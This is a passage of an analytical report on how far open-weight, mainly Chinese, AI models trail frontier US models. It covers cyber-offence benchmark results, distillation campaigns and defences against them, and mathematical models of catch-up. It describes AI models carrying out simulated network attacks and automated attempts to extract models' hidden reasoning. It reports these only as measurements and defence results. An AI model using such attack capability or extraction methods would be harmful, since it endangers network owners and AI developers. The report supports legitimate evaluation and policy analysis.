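ExploitBench, one of their tests, measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The leading American models scored 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome on any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so on about 20.

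UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. They also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, so the scores reflect underlying ability, not what an ordinary customer can get. ExploitBench is public, which again suggests that a hard task can reveal a large gap even when its questions are not secret.

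### The British study of hacking ability

In its own July study, UK AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill. Of these, 18 suit people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight normally need an expert with more than ten years' experience. The models had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model released five months before it.

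UK AISI also tested models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by the institute's estimate. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the frontier even at release. The institute's headline range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates DeepSeek's lag on long tasks.

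The longer lag on the network is weaker evidence, because UK AISI has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also could not tell from the results whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months in the institute's unpublished tests. Part of the improvement may come from the leaders speeding up, as happened with the ECI. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate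 of the doubling time to 4.7 months.

At the slower rate, a lag of six to ten months means the leader can handle tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as followers can. At the faster rate, a lag of four to seven months means tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Followers may therefore have gained no ground in task length, even though the lag in months shrank. But the faster rate is an average since late 2024, so it also covers most of the earlier period. If that rate held throughout, followers did gain ground.

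Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, reached a similar result with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It found that open models were 5.7 months behind the leading models, as The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The length of the tasks that models could handle had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as the leading models could.

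### Whether open models have matched the April jump

Two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat even the faster trend. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks in one of UK AISI's test suites, Help Net Security reports. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the 32-step attack, succeeding in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten. UK AISI warned that the lag of four to seven months it had found could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat this jump, because GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had caught up only with older models.

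Three months later, Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, but its average attempt reached only step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A follower can thus show a capability before it can use it reliably. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

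Some experts still thought open models were far from matching Mythos Preview's greatest strength, building working attacks. "Nothing open-weight is close to that," Drew Dennison, chief technology officer of the security company Semgrep, told SC Media in *More Mythos-like models are coming*. Anthropic expected many companies to have Mythos-like models within six to 12 months.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic's researchers tested it on ExploitBench. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a model from April. Z.ai had nearly matched that model on this test in four to five months.

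Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic has a reason to stress the danger, because it competes with Z.ai and objects to how Z.ai released the model. But Z.ai's own figures are consistent with the conclusion. It reported an ExploitBench score of 54%, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. CAISI had measured 57% for Mythos Preview and 41% for GPT-5.5, though with a different set-up.

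Kumari reports that on a private Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had failed completely, so practice on a public test does not explain all of its improvement.

By August, however, Anthropic had a newer, stronger model, Mythos 5, which Z.ai put at 78% on ExploitBench. In a six-hour test of building attacks, Mythos 5 completed 247 tasks and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 completed 130. GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead only at finding and confirming flaws, with 84.5% against 83.8%, according to CNA.

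Broader tests also put GLM-5.3 further behind. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that it completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated operations at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, non-identical test. It also reports that the US government put GLM-5.3 about four months behind in hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer lag, based on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests.

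These two estimates differ on whether GLM-5.3, launched in August, has caught up with the April jump. A four-month lag puts it near the level of April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out, but a lag of six to seven months puts it near the level of January or February, before either was on sale. An open-weight model has therefore come close to the April level at building attacks from known flaws, but the evidence is mixed on whether it has done so across hacking as a whole.

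On live systems, a skilled team can make up for some of a model's lag with the software it builds around the model. In summer 2026, the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find weaknesses in the networks of banks, airlines and government agencies, as Metz reported in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*. Dennison told SC Media that in Semgrep's tests, adding software around a model made more difference than changing the model.

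## How followers copied earlier breakthroughs, and who has not caught up

DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 about four months after OpenAI announced it. An academic team came close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, in about seven months. Both teams worked from limited public information, which supports the claim that leads in AI are short. But other companies and governments stayed further behind, even though they could read the same papers and some had more money. American officials credit much of China's speed to distillation, but nobody has shown how many months it saves.

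### From o1 to R1

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 and released the finished version in December. It hid the model's reasoning from users and did not publish the training method. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with open weights and a paper describing how it built the model. Its main technique was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and is trained to do more of whatever led to correct ones. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, against 75.7% for o1.

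R1 also seems to have needed much less compute than o1. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho gives 4 × 10^24 operations for training R1 and 4 × 10^25 for o1. Ho calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and spent little compute on the reasoning training that followed, so o1 may have used well over or well under ten times as much compute as R1.

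DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million understates what the company spent. The figure covers the final training run of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, and leaves out earlier experiments. According to Ho, AI companies use most of their compute for such experiments.

DeepSeek may also have trained on output from OpenAI's models. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, later said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek still had to work out the reinforcement learning and run it.

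The four months between the two announcements are only a rough guide to how long copying took. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make DeepSeek's delay longer. But Ho has heard secondhand that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025, a month after R1, so laboratories may not have released their models in the order they mastered the method.

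### AlphaFold 2 in a university laboratory

AlphaFold 2 won a blind protein-prediction contest called CASP14 in late 2020. DeepMind outlined the system but held back the exact architecture and training methods until it published a paper on 15 July 2021. The same day, academic researchers published RoseTTAFold, which they had built from the outline. By Ho's reading of the published charts, RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2% on a scale where 100% means the predicted shape matches the real one.

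The academics trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 Nvidia chips. Ho estimates that this took 1.4 × 10^21 operations, about half of AlphaFold 2's total, though the estimate rests on uncertain assumptions about how efficiently the chips ran. R1 took almost 3,000 times as many operations as RoseTTAFold. The case therefore shows how fast ideas can spread when hardware is no obstacle, but is a poor guide to copying a frontier language model.

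### Papers, proof that something works, and people

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. Ho asks whether copying can make up for a shortage of that size. It can only if it helps followers more than leaders, because if both sides learn to get twice as much from each chip, the ratio between them stays the same.

Published research helps leaders as well as followers. The leading laboratories can use whatever DeepSeek publishes, such as GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute and compares several of a model's answers to the same question. Some inventions help the leader more. Ho points out that the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings larger gains to developers with more compute.

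American companies also gain capability from Chinese open-weight models. According to Fortune (2026), Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, and Cursor, which makes programming software, used Kimi to help build Composer 2.

Proof that an approach works more clearly favors followers, because the leader already has it. But rich and poor followers get the news equally quickly, and both still have to do the work. In Ho's example, a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If they could learn everything they needed by copying, they could skip most of those experiments.

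Researchers who change jobs can take unpublished knowledge with them. Some have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, a French company with much less compute, but higher pay gives researchers a reason to move to American companies instead. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for local prices, Ho still finds that the American companies pay about twice as much. Ho believes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

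Researchers who return to China can matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, studied at Tsinghua University under Tang Jie, who later founded Z.ai, and then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Yang turned down a job at Apple to start a company in China, according to Antena 3's *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială*. The doctorate predates ChatGPT, so Yang returned with research training rather than knowledge of how to build today's frontier models.

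Economists have measured how much companies in other industries gain from one another's research. One paper that Ho cites found that a company's market value rose by 2% to 3% when firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. An effect of that size seems far too small to offset a tenfold shortage of compute, though the paper measured market value rather than model capability.

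### Theft of secrets and of model weights

Stealing a model's weights would help a follower most, at least at first. The thief would have the leader's current model without having to train it, but would not gain the skill to build the next one. Developers of open-weight models have already given their weights away, so the risk falls mainly on the closed American laboratories.

The best public evidence concerns other kinds of theft. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Those secrets concerned Google's chips and data-centre systems. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against cyberattacks, linked Chinese hackers to more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies,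 according to The Washington Times (2026). That figure doesn't show what the attackers took.

Neither example involves a Chinese company running a stolen frontier model. The steady lag of several months in public scores would also be unlikely if Chinese developers regularly obtained American weights, although a thief might keep a stolen model for private use.

### What distillation can transfer

In the original form of distillation, a small "student" model learns the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to every possible output. Customers of a closed model normally don't get all those probabilities, so rivals have to train on the model's written answers instead.

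DeepSeek demonstrated the method with its own model, R1, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. The company used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and then trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
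| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model reached 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME, which has harder problems. Its GPQA result is weaker than it looks, because each question has four options and guessing would earn 25%. How much of R1's ability a student seems to gain therefore depends heavily on the test. These students also learned from R1's full reasoning, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic hide the full reasoning of their own models.

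The savings in compute are just as uneven. A distilled model needed several orders of magnitude less pre-training compute to reach a given score on MATH, but the saving on GPQA was only severalfold. Ho thinks a severalfold saving is also plausible across a broad range of skills. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation.

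Ho tentatively concludes that copying probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. For example, if distillation were equivalent to having four times as much compute, the follower would still be short by a factor of 2.5. R1 doesn't fit this conclusion well, since it came close to o1 with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. Ho accepts that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models can be an exception, but notes that OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, made that breakthrough.

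The conclusion applies only to catching up with the leader. A follower can stay several months behind without closing the whole compute gap, because it only has to match an older model and training methods become more efficient in the meantime. Ho suspects that the capability gap has held fairly steady because the compute gap has, and doubts that it will narrow much in the next two or three years.

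Some model developers think that distillation matters less than it once did. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) writes that Zyphra, an AI developer, and Chinese laboratories mostly use distilled data to get training started, and that the big gains then come from reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a follower can't copy that later stage because the model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the compute.

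Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distilled examples help most when a follower enters a field where it is weak, such as advanced physics. The strongest model is often not the best one to distill from, and developers of open models have found that a smaller one sometimes works better. Losing access to the newest American model may therefore set a follower back less than expected.

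### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models in breach of its terms. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

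Lambert estimated that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were enough for a small experiment but would have a negligible effect on its next model. By his estimate, Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, compared with 20 billion in a similar training set for Olmo 3. That much data could meaningfully improve a model, but only if the developer worked out how to use it, because training on another model's outputs sometimes makes a model worse. Lambert did not think distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' success, and doubted that anyone could easily express its benefit in months.

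The dispute sharpened after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3 (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Moonshot denied the accusation. One of its employees, Randy Xian, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days between the two launches (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Fable had also been available briefly in June, but that was still less than seven weeks before K3's release. Lambert also thinks Fable probably came too late to have affected K3 as a teacher.

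This argument doesn't cover older Claude and GPT models, which Moonshot could have used for much longer. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reported that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. K3's training data therefore probably included text written by Claude. The finding can't show how much K3 learned from that text, or whether Moonshot collected it on purpose.

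OpenAI later tied a July campaign to people associated with Moonshot, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The campaign peaked on 24 and 25 July, after K3's launch, so requests from those days can't have helped build the launched model.

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. They said Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models since mid-2025, and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out the cost of distilled data, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence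 advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but did not claim that it directed them.

China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly, according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. It had argued in July that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them, and that many American companies distil Chinese models (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The Thinking Machines case lends some support to the second argument, though Moonshot had published the weights of the model concerned.

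China's replies did not address the allegations about individual companies, as The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* pointed out. None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory.

Large-scale distillation very probably took place. Anthropic and OpenAI could see the account records, and both reached similar conclusions, though they compete with the companies they accused. The agencies' stronger claim, that distillation is the core of Chinese development, is much less certain. Request counts measure how much data a company took, but finding out how much that data improved its model would require training the same model with and without it, which only the Chinese developer could do.

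### What stronger defences may reveal

In April OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing data about copying attempts. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the Associated Press (2026) that picking out unauthorised distillation among ordinary requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". In her Senate testimony that month, Toner (2026) said that AI companies also have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

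Anthropic and OpenAI reported better results against distillation in the autumn. On 12 October Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times less of Claude's hidden reasoning than before, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported that automated attempts to recover hidden reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

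OpenAI also tested how much a model's hidden reasoning helps a copier. It trained two copies of a student model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive security, one with the teacher's exact reasoning and the other with the summaries that ordinary users get. After initial training, the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it did better only when both could use the most compute tested, and worse when they had less, as OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reported. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to block only part of what distillation can transfer. Both students learned from the teacher, so the experiment doesn't measure the total benefit of distillation.

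If distillation is as important as the US agencies think, China's lag should grow now that these defences are in place. But the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so the cause of any change will be hard to identify. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had less access to chips, and that DeepSeek was having to deal with the new defences. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories most, because large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data of their own.

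### Well-funded followers that stayed further behind

R1 and Kimi K3 are famous because they came close to the frontier. Judging the speed of copying by them alone leaves out the companies and countries that tried and did less well.

The United Arab Emirates had money and chips early. In September 2023 its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, close to the number used for R1. Falcon was among the best open-weight models at the time but weaker than GPT-4, which was six months old. Two years later, an Emirati team built its reasoning model, K2 Think, on Alibaba's Qwen.

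In August 2025, South Korea's government chose five domestic teams to build national models, aiming for 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 it dropped the team led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, whose model used a component from Qwen. Open weights quickly gave developers in both countries useful parts, but not the expertise to build a frontier model.

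Meta had far more compute than any Chinese laboratory. It used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024. DeepSeek's R1, released six months later, needed about a tenth as much and was clearly better at reasoning. Meta then reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, and went on a hiring spree. By November 2026 it ranked above the Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Tom's Hardware. A company with Meta's resources can evidently recover, but Meta took well over a year to do so.

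Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, but its open-weight model, Ergo, was almost twice as far behind the closed frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro in Raschka's December count. Mistral, which had strong researchers but little compute, was among the leading open-weight developers in 2023 and 2024, before Chinese companies overtook it.

The fast followers had very different resources. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, relied on one of the world's largest computing clusters, and Ho suspects that its Grok 3 and Grok 4 models were inefficient for their size. Moonshot, founded the same year, had far fewer resources. It raised $2 billion in May 2026 and had annual revenue of just over $200 million, according to Fortune. But its backers included Alibaba and Tencent, and Kratsios alleged that it had also obtained servers with restricted Nvidia chips. Z.ai started in 2019, so it had years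 of experience.

All three had a team that could build a large model from start to finish and enough compute to keep training new ones. Lambert credits the Chinese laboratories with excellent systems for reinforcement learning, the training stage that distillation can't replace. Meta had compute and Mistral had good researchers, but neither was enough on its own to keep them near the frontier. Access to a strong teacher model doesn't explain why some followers were faster than others, because R1's licence lets anyone train on its outputs.

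The pattern is only suggestive because there are so few cases. But the published lags are for the fastest followers in a large field, so a government with money but no experienced team should expect to be further behind.

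## Mathematical models of catching up

A follower can keep matching the leader's old capabilities without ever catching up, because the progress that makes old capabilities cheaper also advances the frontier. Simple models of this process suggest that a lead of about seven months would grow only slowly if copying became harder. They also show how a gap can narrow on one measure while widening on another. Most of the numbers in these models are assumptions, and nobody has measured the most important one, how fast knowledge spreads from leader to follower.

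### Why cheaper training helps both sides

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper as chips and training methods improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of a program that labels photographs. Reaching 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They describe two effects of this trend:

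- The access effect: a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it.
- The performance effect: a given budget buys more performance, so the developers with the largest budgets reach new capabilities first.

Both effects come from the same improvement, so they happen together. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a model, a follower spends $100 million, and efficiency triples every year. After 25 months, the follower's $100 million buys what the leader's $1 billion bought at the start, but the leader's $1 billion now buys ten times as much. The follower has reached the old frontier and is still as far behind the leader as before.

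Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that developers can use only the models they train. They then drop these assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret, which widens the gap, while published weights and theft narrow it. Followers can also narrow the gap when extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves accuracy very little.

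If both developers in the example also tripled their spending every year, the lag would be almost 13 months. CAISI measured a lag of about half that, six months, for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, even though Z.ai spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic. Total spending is only a rough guide to what went into one model, but the comparison suggests that followers get help from the leader that budgets and shared efficiency gains don't explain.

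### An equation for the gap

Gan's model of a pause includes that help. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction, δ, of the capability gap each month. In the full model, the follower's own research speeds up as its compute and capability grow. The equation is simpler if the speeds are constant. Let G be the gap, v the leader's speed and u the speed of the follower's own research. Then:

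dG/dt = v − u − δG

A wide gap gives the follower a lot to learn from the leader, so the gap shrinks. A narrow gap leaves little to learn, so it widens again (as long as v is larger than u). It settles where the right-hand side is zero:

steady gap = (v − u) / δ

Dividing by v turns this into a steady lag of (1 − u/v) / δ months. From a starting gap G₀, the gap approaches its steady level G* along this path:

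G(t) = G* + (G₀ − G*)e^(−δt)

In this example, v is 14 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the frontier rises on its index. The follower's own research is assumed to add half as much, 7 points a year, and the steady gap is assumed to be 8 points, close to what China's average lag of seven months implies. The difference between the two speeds is 7 points a year, or 0.583 a month, so δ is 0.583 / 8, or about 0.073. This means diffusion closes about 7% of the gap each month.

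Gan's formula for the catch-up time is ln(1 + δG/u) / δ. If the leader stopped, this follower would need about 9.5 months to catch up, compared with a lag of 6.9 months.

Suppose that better security halves δ. The steady gap doubles to 16 points, but the actual gap takes years to approach that level and is still less than 11 points after one year. Anthropic has spoken of a lead of 12 to 24 months. Even a 12-month lead, which corresponds to a 14-point gap, would take about 38 months to open.

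The gap opens much faster if the follower's own research slows down too. All the rows below start from a gap of 8 points.

| Change | Steady gap | Steady lag | Time to reach a 14-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 points | 6.9 months | Never |
| u halved | 12 points | 10.3 months | Never |
| δ halved | 16 points | 13.7 months | 38 months |
| δ halved, u cut by a quarter | 20 points | 17.1 months | 19 months |
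| Both halved | 24 points | 20.6 months | 13 months |

Gan models hardware limits as slowing the follower's own research and better algorithm security as reducing diffusion. In Gan's fuller model, a follower takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped advancing. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months, and cutting the follower's own speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months. In practice the two kinds of policy probably overlap, since a follower with few chips also has less capacity to test and use what it learns.

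### What the data say about the equation

The leader's speed, v, has the best support. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that led its index on release between September 2024 and June 2026, so it is fair to assume that v was constant over that period.

Nobody has measured u or δ separately. Gan chose a δ of 10.6% a month to fit two numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, the follower is six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. This δ implies that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, but that percentage follows from the scenario and is not evidence about China.

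A single observed gap isn't enough to determine how much a follower depends on its own research, because very different followers can have the same gap. An 8-point gap fits a follower whose own research contributes nothing and whose δ is about 15% a month. It also fits one whose own research would advance it 10.5 points a year and whose δ is below 4% a month. Halving each follower's own research would leave the first one's gap unchanged and widen the second's to 20 points. People who agree on every benchmark score could therefore still disagree widely about what chip controls would achieve.

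The closest thing to a test of the equation comes from users' votes on Arena. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied 106 occasions when one of 12 developers replaced its top model. For eight categories, such as coding and creative writing, they compared the developer's gap to its best rival before the release with its improvement afterwards. They allowed for each developer's usual progress in a category and for how much everyone improved that quarter. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement.

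Some of this effect could be due to chance. If bad luck in the voting gives a model too low a rating, both its gap and its successor's improvement look too large. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, and the estimate barely changed. They also split a sample of votes in half at random and rated the same models on each half, which produced a false effect of only about 1 point per 10.

Improvement was greater where the gap was wider, as Gan's equation assumes. But the 4.8 points measure improvement per release rather than per month, so they don't give a value for δ. They also don't show that the followers learned from the leader. Developers improved most where they themselves were weak, rather than simply where a rival was unusually strong, so some may just have been fixing their own worst faults.

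Arena's ratings have also moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53%, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader more than doubled. This is good evidence that voters have more near-equal models to choose from, but weaker evidence that the gaps have narrowed on harder tasks.

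### How the measure can decide the answer

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same two developers can converge on one measure and diverge on another. It models a leader whose training spending grows exponentially and a follower whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the follower keeps improving, but more slowly than the leader.

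P(C) is the score that a model gets on a measure with effective compute C, meaning compute adjusted for better chips and algorithms. Both developers start with effective compute C₀, and the leader's grows by a factor b each year while the follower's grows by a smaller factor a. The two converge on the measure if the gap between their scores after t years, P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀), shrinks to zero as t increases. This always happens when the measure has an upper limit, because both developers eventually get close to it. If there is no upper limit and P grows smoothly enough, it happens only when P grows more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow.

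Fogelson and colleagues apply this to METR's data on how long a task a model can complete. They start both developers at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023 and assume that the leader's task length doubles every seven months. From estimates of past growth in spending and efficiency, they calculate that the follower moves along the same path at about 55% of the leader's speed. They call the results stylised estimates, not forecasts. Their formulas give these values:

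| Date | Success on a one-hour task (leader / follower) | Task length at 50% success (leader / follower) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 83% / 49% | 6.3 hours / 1 hour |
| March 2028 | 96% / 69% | 37 hours / 2.6 hours |
| March 2033 | Nearly 100% / 97% | 14,000 hours / 67 hours |

A follower can nearly match the leader's score while falling further behind in time. The gap in scores on one-hour tasks falls from 34 percentage points to about three, while the gap in task length grows from five hours to about seven years of full-time work. The follower's lag is the same on both measures and grows from 19 months in 2026 to four and a half years in 2033.

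Chinese developers are better placed than the follower in this model because they have not kept their budgets fixed. The model also assumes that everyone gets the same improvements in chips and algorithms, so it overstates the follower's progress if leaders keep their best methods secret. Fogelson and colleagues think secrecy would delay convergence on measures with an upper limit, but would not prevent it unless shared progress stopped altogether.

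Percentage scores such as LiveBench's have an upper limit, so they tend to show followers catching up. Epoch AI's index has no fixed limit, and research that Fogelson and colleagues cite finds that capability on this scale rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. On such a scale, the gap keeps widening if the leader's compute grows at a faster rate than the followers'.

The right measure depends on what someone needs the model to do. A stronger chess program helps in a match against another program, but not against a human, because a cheap phone can already beat any human. Similarly, if a model can already guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, a better model may add little to the harm. For such capabilities, Fogelson and colleagues conclude that chip controls can delay a rival but can't hold it back permanently.

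A small lead could decide a contest between an attacker's model and a defender's model, even if both score above 99% on a fixed test. Small differences also matter in a job with hundreds of steps, because a model that succeeds at 99.9% of steps fails a tenth as often as one that succeeds at 99%.

### Whether a lead compounds

So far, the leader's speed has not depended on its lead. That would change if better AI made AI research faster. The leader would have the best AI for research and would use it to build a still better model, so a small lead could grow into a large one. Pilz and colleagues mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2023.

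But each advance tends to be harder to find than the last, which slows progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine whether progress would still accelerate if the number of researchers and the supply of compute stayed the same. They find that it would if each additional point of capability on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is about 9% per point since coding agents became available, based on how much engineers reportedly gain from AI. They expect this figure to rise, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

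These figures also give a rough estimate of how much a lead helps research. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, an 8-point lead would make the leader about twice as productive as the follower (1.09⁸ ≈ 2.0). But the leader is also working on harder problems, and would need to be about three times as productive (1.15⁸ ≈ 3.1) to advance as fast as the follower does through its own research. Better AI alone would therefore not widen the lead today. If each point raised productivity by 20%, the leader would be 4.3 times as productive, and better AI alone would start to widen the lead.

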